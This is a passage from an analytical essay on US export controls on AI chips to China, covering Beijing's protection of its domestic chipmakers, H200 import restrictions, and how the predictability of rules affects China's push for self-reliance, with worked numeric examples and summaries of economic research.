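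Beijing had not removed Nvidia chips from the Chinese market. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips there in six months, so the two figures cannot describe the same market. Some of those chips may have been weaker models, and others may have reached China without Nvidia counting them as Chinese sales.

Huawei also has to share the protected market. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to the H20, and at least nine Chinese AI chipmakers have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips. But these firms compete for the limited output of the same few factories, so having more chip designers does not necessarily increase the number of chips made.

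### A market with a reserved half

In the earlier import example, Chinese companies want 1,000 AI chips a year and prefer imported ones, and Chinese factories can make 500. Suppose Beijing now adds a purchase rule that reserves half the market, or 500 chips, for domestic suppliers.

| Imports the exporter offers | Chinese sales, no rule | Chinese sales, half reserved | Total chips China gets, half reserved |
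|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 300 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| 600 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

With the rule in place, Chinese factories sell 500 chips whatever the exporter does, whereas a generous exporter could otherwise take all their sales. The exporter can still decide whether China gets 500 chips or 1,000, but it can no longer use its chips to weaken Chinese chipmakers. The rule also protects their prices, because a company that has used up its import allowance can't threaten to buy from Nvidia instead.

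A fixed quota works badly when Chinese capacity is well above or below it. Beijing could instead admit only enough imports to cover the demand that Chinese factories cannot meet. The next table compares the policies when the exporter offers 600 chips.

| Chinese capacity | Chinese sales, no rule | Chinese sales, half reserved | Chinese sales, imports only fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
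| 500 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 800 | 400 | 500 | 800 |

When Chinese factories can make only 200 chips, the fixed quota only hurts China. It blocks 100 imported chips that those factories can't replace, so the country gets 700 chips rather than 800. When capacity reaches 800, the quota protects sales of only 500 of the chips the factories can make. The gap-filling policy avoids both problems, because Chinese factories always sell everything they make and China never turns away a chip it needs.

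Gap-filling therefore gives Chinese chipmakers the same prospect of sales as a complete foreign ban, without the shortage. It also weakens the argument that selling chips to China discourages investment in new Chinese factories. An investor who expects officials to cut the import allowance once a factory opens has little reason to worry about competition from the H200. American sales would then add to China's computing power while hardly slowing the growth of its chip industry.

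But investors have to believe Beijing's promise to protect the market. Alibaba and ByteDance will press for more imports whenever Chinese chips disappoint them, and a government that worries about falling behind in AI may give in. Chinese chipmakers can rely more on an American ban, because their customers cannot get it lifted by lobbying. So a foreign ban may still encourage some research even if Beijing intends to protect the market.

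### Why leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong?

Beijing has been stricter with the H200 than a policy of letting imports fill gaps in domestic supply would require. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong match the processing power of about 790,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is more than half the total number of Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese companies were short of computing power and wanted the H200s. Huawei could not have filled those orders that year, so it would have lost few immediate sales if Beijing had let the chips in.

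Officials may have kept H200s out to push more of China's best engineers to work with CANN, Huawei's software. In September 2026 Huawei moved CANN to open-source development by its users, so the more users it has, the faster it should improve. The stored H200s may also have been useful in bargaining with Washington, or officials may have distrusted chips that an American laboratory had inspected. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

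Keeping foreign chips outside the mainland could also have let China use their computing power without giving up its home market. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia while buying Huawei chips for its data centers at home. Beijing's reaction to the American rule on remote access in November fits this explanation. China was still limiting H200 imports itself, but its Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to the rule, which made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad.

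The American rule works against this division of the market. The less computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, the more Beijing gives up by keeping H200s out. Washington can therefore exert some influence over how strictly Beijing protects the market, but only by making China's shortage worse.

Beijing also lacks full control over its own companies. A company that finds Huawei's software unreliable has a strong reason to get around Beijing's purchase rules, just as smugglers' customers have got around American export controls.

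### Did permission to sell come too late?

One reading of these events is that the controls themselves made Beijing protect the market. Before the controls, officials asked Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the companies mostly ignored the request. After Washington showed it could cut off a company's supply overnight, buying from Huawei became a reasonable precaution, and companies were less resistant to orders to do so. By the time Trump offered the H200, Beijing had built its policy around doing without American chips. James took this view in August, judging that the deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had cornered the market. "Cornered" is an exaggeration, since Nvidia was still the largest single supplier in IDC's figures for the first half of the year.

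The other reading is that Beijing would have reserved the market for Chinese chipmakers anyway and admits imports only where Chinese chips fall short. Analysts quoted by Feng called the July exception a "middle-ground solution" to ease the shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while Chinese chipmakers develop better chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert quoted by the state-run *Global Times*, said that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware, but that many tasks that involve running models do not. In June, China Mobile's Hubei branch and Huawei tested Ascend hardware for this kind of work on a live telecom network.

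Supporters of the second reading can explain Nvidia's old 95% share by pointing out that reserving a market makes sense only when a domestic firm can supply it, and before the controls no Chinese AI chip came close to Nvidia's. On this view, Beijing would have begun to protect Huawei's product as soon as it was usable. But the controls helped Huawei find customers for that product. Without the controls, Huawei might have taken several more years to become a serious supplier, and Beijing might have had little to protect in 2025.

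Both readings predict the refusals of the H20 and H200, so the refusals give little reason to prefer one reading over the other. They do count against one version of the first reading, in which Chinese companies had themselves lost interest in Nvidia. Companies still wanted the H200s when Beijing held them up, so the resistance came mainly from the government.

The most likely explanation combines the two. Beijing had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry long before 2019, but it probably forced its leading AI companies to use Chinese chips only after foreign supply had become unreliable and Huawei had chips to sell. American controls contributed to both changes.

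On either reading, offering China more lagging chips now is unlikely to take much business from Huawei, because Beijing decides how many get in. The readings have different implications for products that the United States has not yet restricted. If controls cause Beijing to protect a market, leaving a product uncontrolled may keep Chinese buyers purchasing from foreign suppliers for a long time. If Beijing protects every market that its own firms can supply, doing so only delays the loss of those buyers until a Chinese product is good enough.

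### What would tell the two readings apart?

Comparing products would be the best way to test whether the controls caused the purchase rules. If they did, the rules should be strictest for products that Washington has restricted, and should follow soon after each restriction. If Beijing was following its own plan, the rules should appear when a Chinese product becomes usable, whether or not Washington has restricted the foreign one. The allowance for advanced production lines in the reported 50% tool rule fits the second pattern, as does the requirement that H200 buyers explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. The rule for data centers fits both patterns, because by 2025 the United States had restricted AI chips and Huawei could make them.

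Researchers could also compare state-owned and private buyers of the same product. CSIS reports that Chinese companies are switching to domestic suppliers of ordinary chips because they fear future controls, the government is pressing them to switch, and Chinese products have improved. If private companies that had no instructions from officials switched soon after the restrictions of 2019 and 2022, before Chinese chips had improved much, they probably did so for fear of American controls. If mainly state-owned companies switched, official orders probably mattered more.

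Dated drafts of the purchase rules would be more direct evidence, especially any from before Huawei went on the Entity List in May 2019. The public documents from that period set production targets, but these do not show that officials were prepared to make Alibaba or Tencent buy a worse chip.

If Nvidia resumes shipments, import approvals in 2027 will also help show whether Beijing is using foreign chips only to fill gaps in domestic supply. If it is, it should admit fewer of them as Huawei's output grows, and more if Huawei runs short of memory. If Beijing rejects foreign chips even during a severe shortage, it must value independence from American suppliers more than the computing power it is giving up. That would not show whether American controls caused this preference.

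## Do predictable rules weaken the push for self-reliance?

In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year. The rule extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. On the suspension's final day, BIS extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). China responded by extending the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organizations by the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

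A Chinese factory that is half owned by a listed firm may therefore be able to buy an American machine in December 2026 without knowing whether it can get spare parts in February. It has good reason to look for a Chinese supplier, even though the American one can still sell to it.

### Paying for a second supplier

Suppose a Chinese cloud company depends on a foreign chip and would lose $100 million if supplies stopped. It could keep a Chinese supplier ready by testing its chips, adapting software to them and ordering some every year. This would cost $15 million a year and reduce the loss from a cutoff to $40 million. This insurance is worth buying if the chance of a cutoff in a given year is above 25%, because 25% of the $60 million it would save is $15 million. The Chinese supplier gets the orders whether or not a cutoff happens.

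Clearer rules can increase demand for Chinese suppliers of some products, because a company that knows a product will be banned has more reason to switch than one that faces a small risk. But clear rules also leave companies with fewer products to worry about. Suppose a company buys ten foreign products, the same costs apply to each, and it knows how many of them Washington will ban next year. Under vague rules it has reason to worry about all ten, because it doesn't know which ones will be banned, while under clear rules it has to worry only about those that will be.

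| Products that Washington will ban | Risk to each product under vague rules | Products that get a Chinese supplier, vague rules | Products that get a Chinese supplier, clear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 10 | 6 |

Clear rules help the foreign seller a great deal when buyers are already nervous, but hurt it slightly when they are not. The rules have been revised so often since 2022 that Chinese chip companies are probably nervous.

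### Political risk and patents

The best evidence that the mere risk of losing a supplier leads to research comes from a much wider range of industries. Flynn, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change*, studied how American inventors responded when politics became less stable in the countries that supplied their industry. (Joel Flynn is an economist at Yale, not the Carrick Flynn who recommended controls on chipmaking tools.)

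They took each country's political risk from a commercial index that covers corruption, expropriation, military involvement in politics and similar dangers. To find an industry's exposure, they multiplied each supplier country's score by the square of its share of American imports and added the results. Squaring gives extra weight to dominant suppliers, so a country that provides 60% of the imports counts nine times as much as one with the same risk score that provides 20%. For most of the analysis they used import shares from before 2000, so that later research could not affect the measure.

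When an industry's exposure to political risk in its supplier countries rose by one standard deviation, American patents in that industry rose by about 22%. The margin of error runs from a tenth of that effect to nearly twice it. But patents did not rise before the risk did, and political risk in the countries that bought the industry's exports had no clear effect, which suggests that inventors were responding to the threat to their supplies.

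Firms that already did a fair amount of research, but were not the leaders, responded most. This fits the model Flynn and colleagues use, in which the weakest firms keep importing, the strongest never needed imports, and some of those in between develop an alternative as insurance. Alibaba, which buys Nvidia's chips and also designs its own, looks like one of these in-between firms. The model also predicts that the risky country loses exports even if the feared disruption never happens.

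The worldwide effect was about a quarter as large as the American one, and it appeared only in industries where a country already held many patents. Risk in non-allied countries led to more research, but risk in allies had no detectable effect. China's chip industry has plenty of engineers and depends on a rival, so on both counts it should respond strongly.

Firms responded to risk in the fields where they did research, but not to risk that affected their foreign competitors. This result does not fit well with the market-size effect. If Chinese firms behave the same way, fear of a cutoff drives self-reliance mainly through companies that need a substitute for Nvidia's chips, and less through chipmakers that hope to win Nvidia's customers.

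Political risk also differs from the risk of an export control. Flynn and colleagues measured changes that made a disruption more likely or more severe, and they say they did not study pure uncertainty. Their results therefore support the claim that a higher risk of denial leads to more research, but not that an unpredictable policy leads to more research than a predictable ban. They cite the efficient AI models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a response to possible future restrictions. The example is weak because American chip controls had already been in force for more than two years when DeepSeek's best-known model came out in January 2025.

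### What American sellers report

Chinese buyers rarely explain their choices in public, so most of the evidence about them comes from American companies that lost them as customers. Half of the American firms in a 2025 survey had lost sales because Chinese customers switched suppliers due to uncertainty, according to the World Economic Forum's *US companies cut investments in China to record lows. Here's why* (2025). Kyle Sullivan's *Member Survey 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 56% for members of the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business in China. But that survey's question covered "policy restrictions or uncertainty", so the effect of uncertainty can't be separated from that of the restrictions.

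Slow licensing creates uncertainty even when the rules do not change. BIS took an average of 38 days to process a license application in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, according to figures cited in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026). In the council's July survey of 31 companies, almost a third had applications pending for one to two years. A factory manager cannot plan production around a license that may take two months or two years. In the same survey, 82% of companies said their pending licenses covered goods with comparable alternatives from non-American suppliers, and 73% said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of delays.

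The council lobbies for easier trade, its survey was small, and companies with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show how many customers would have stayed under stable rules, because Beijing was pressing many of the same customers to buy Chinese products.

### Why a dominant supplier might limit its own power

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, work out how countries protect themselves from a supplier that could exploit their dependence. Their basic model is about financial services, such as payment systems. It makes these main assumptions:

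- One country controls a service that others want, and each of the others has a home version of its own.
- Both versions get better as more people use them.
- Each government decides how far to favor its home version before the dominant supplier makes any demands, and cannot change this later.
- The supplier then demands payment and cuts off anyone who refuses.

The supplier can demand everything a buyer gains by using the foreign service instead of the home version. The buyer is then no better off than if it used only the home version, which is worse than it could have been because fewer people use it. Each government foresees this, so it blocks the foreign service and subsidizes the home version, leaving the supplier with no customers and therefore no power.

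Suppose a country gets $100 of value from the foreign service, $60 from a home version that everybody there uses, and $40 from a home version it has neglected.

| What the country does | What the supplier does | Country keeps | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the foreign service | Takes all it can | $40 | $60 |
| Blocks it and builds up the home version | Nothing | $60 | $0 |
| Relies on the foreign service | Promises to take only $20, and does so | $80 | $20 |
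| Relies on the foreign service | Promises to take only $20, then takes all it can | $40 | $60 |

Clayton and colleagues prove that a dominant foreign supplier does better by binding itself to take a small enough share of the value its service creates than by leaving itself free to take everything. The buying country does best to block the service unless it believes such a promise, in which case it buys the service and both sides gain. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a powerful country can bind itself through international bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

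The promise has to be binding, because the supplier can triple its income by breaking it once the country has neglected its home version. In this example, the country will rely on the promise only if it thinks the chance of the supplier breaking it is below 50%. If a well-used home version were worth $75 instead of $60, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. A shaky American promise might therefore have been enough before Huawei had a usable AI chip, but is much less likely to be enough now.

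The complete break between the countries is an extreme result, and the more general version of the theory predicts only a tendency toward one. The theory is hard to apply to chips mainly because the supplier in the basic model wants to be paid, while Washington wants to keep some products out of China altogether. No promise can reassure China about depending on a product that the United States intends to withhold. The theory fits better for products that Washington is content to sell, such as tools for making older chips. It also fits the times when Washington has used the controls to bargain, as it reportedly did over minerals in 2025.

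Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's power falls quickly once it loses its near-monopoly. A supplier that controls 85% of the supply has much less power than one that controls 95%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere may be enough for a medium-sized country to get by. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore make its customers much harder to threaten without replacing most imports.

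### How predictable has American policy been?

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while holding back their best products, as Becher recounts. Sixteen months later the next administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the published limits. It allowed them again three months after that. Lifting the halt restored supply but probably not buyers' confidence, since no rule prevented another halt.

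Companies also get little warning. The rule on remote access to chips went on public display on November 16, 2026 and took effect three days later. Only some of its provisions were generally expected, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, so even a company that followed BIS closely might have missed it. BIS has reportedly stopped most meetings of its technical advisory committees, where companies used to learn about upcoming rules.

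Approvals can be as hard to predict as refusals. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. A buyer has reason to worry that licenses granted this way will stop when the official leaves or changes his mind.

Officials had good reasons for some of the revisions. If BIS had left the October 2022 limits alone to reassure buyers, Nvidia could have kept selling the H800. A government that discovers loopholes only after writing a rule has to change the rule or accept the loopholes.

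### Lists of trusted buyers

Washington can also offer predictability to selected buyers. The 2007 China Rule created the Validated End-User program, which exempted SMIC and other approved factories in China from normal license review.

In October 2023 BIS used the program to give the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to import American tools. In August 2025 it gave 120 days' notice that it was withdrawing the permission, and it has since reportedly given the companies licenses for one year at a time. A Chinese company has little reason to rely on the program if two companies from an allied country could not.

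The November 2026 rule also makes approved status more valuable. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule leaves factories fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted when its designer is not "approved" or "authorized." This makes it harder for unapproved Chinese designers to use TSMC, and may send more of their orders to SMIC.

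A list of trusted buyers would do most to weaken the push for self-reliance if it covered companies that buy a lot and that Washington is willing to supply, such as makers of car chips. But companies left off the list would probably conclude that they were next to be cut off, and some of those on it might pass goods to restricted firms. Chinese buyers also need Beijing's approval as well as Washington's, as the companies with licenses for the H200 discovered.

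### The case against predictability

Clear limits let sellers design products that fall just under them, and advance notice lets buyers stockpile. Predictable rules also help Beijing decide where to spend its research money. If Washington published a list of products it would not restrict for ten years, Chinese planners could leave those to foreign suppliers and assign their engineers to everything else. In the example with ten products and three bans, clear rules leave China only three products to replace, and it may well replace them sooner.

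Uncertainty about how long a ban will last can also discourage Chinese suppliers. In the worked example at the start, a chip project cost $0.5 billion a year and had an expected profit of $1 billion with a ban and $0.1 billion without one. The firm would go ahead only if it thought the chance of the ban lasting was above about 44%. Washington might scare off investors in Chinese chips by repeatedly lifting and reimposing a ban.

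Unpredictable American rules would deter investment in Chinese chipmakers, but they would also scare customers away from American chips, which helps those same chipmakers. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. For AI chips, it is probably now the loss of customers, because Beijing restricts imports itself. Those restrictions protect Chinese investors if Washington lifts a ban, so unpredictable American rules do little to deter them but still give buyers a reason to leave American suppliers.

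A more basic objection is that predictable rules may come too late to reassure anyone. Some Chinese companies, such as YMTC, began replacing American equipment as early as 2019. American companies also have doubts about the process. Only 30% of those in Zheng's survey thought BIS followed its established procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent.

### What could make a promise credible?

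**Legislation.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change its rules without asking for public comment. Congress could require BIS to give notice and a reason before restricting products it had declared safe to sell. Laws are harder to reverse than regulations, but Congress has more often used them to keep restrictions in place. In 1998 it put commercial satellites under the stricter export rules for weapons, and it did not let the president move them back until 2013. The chip bills before Congress in December 2026 would also add restrictions. If they pass, Chinese chipmakers will have more reason to expect their market to stay protected.

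If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on which tools would stay on sale to China, Washington could not withdraw them without a dispute with its allies. Chinese factories might also trust a Dutch or Japanese supplier more than an American one. The MATCH Act would undermine that trust by letting Washington control foreign machines that contain American parts.

A fixed review date reassures buyers only if supply continues when officials do nothing. The Affiliates Rule, by contrast, comes back into force unless BIS acts, so every deadline renews the threat to supply. In Zheng's survey, 85% of companies said the rule's return would affect them moderately or severely.

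Buyers can work out whether a product is at risk of being restricted if a published rule depends on something they can observe, such as foreign availability. Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold would only partly allow this, because American intelligence agencies would judge how good China's chips were. The January 2026 rule on the H200 published its conditions, but a sale that meets them still needs case-by-case approval. Published criteria would bind BIS more tightly if it had to approve every application that met them.

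Washington could also reduce the harm that a broken promise would do. For example, it could let toolmakers deliver five years of spare parts with each machine for making older chips, so that buyers would have less to fear from a cutoff. The United States would lose some leverage over those buyers, but in Clayton and colleagues' theory, a dominant supplier keeps its customers by giving up some leverage.

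The threat of retaliation may do more than any of these measures to make Washington keep its commitments. In late 2025 China suspended its broadest controls on rare earths for a year as part of a trade truce, according to Sullivan, and reinstating them would hurt American manufacturers. But a truce lasts only while both governments want it. The two-month extensions of November 2026 gave chip factories much less time than they need to plan their equipment.

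No American government will promise to keep supplying China during a war over Taiwan, so a believable promise can cover only lesser risks, such as a trade dispute or a change of president. Such a promise could still matter to the manager of a car-chip factory who is choosing between an American machine and a slightly worse Chinese one. It would matter much less to officials in Beijing, who have to plan for the possibility of war.
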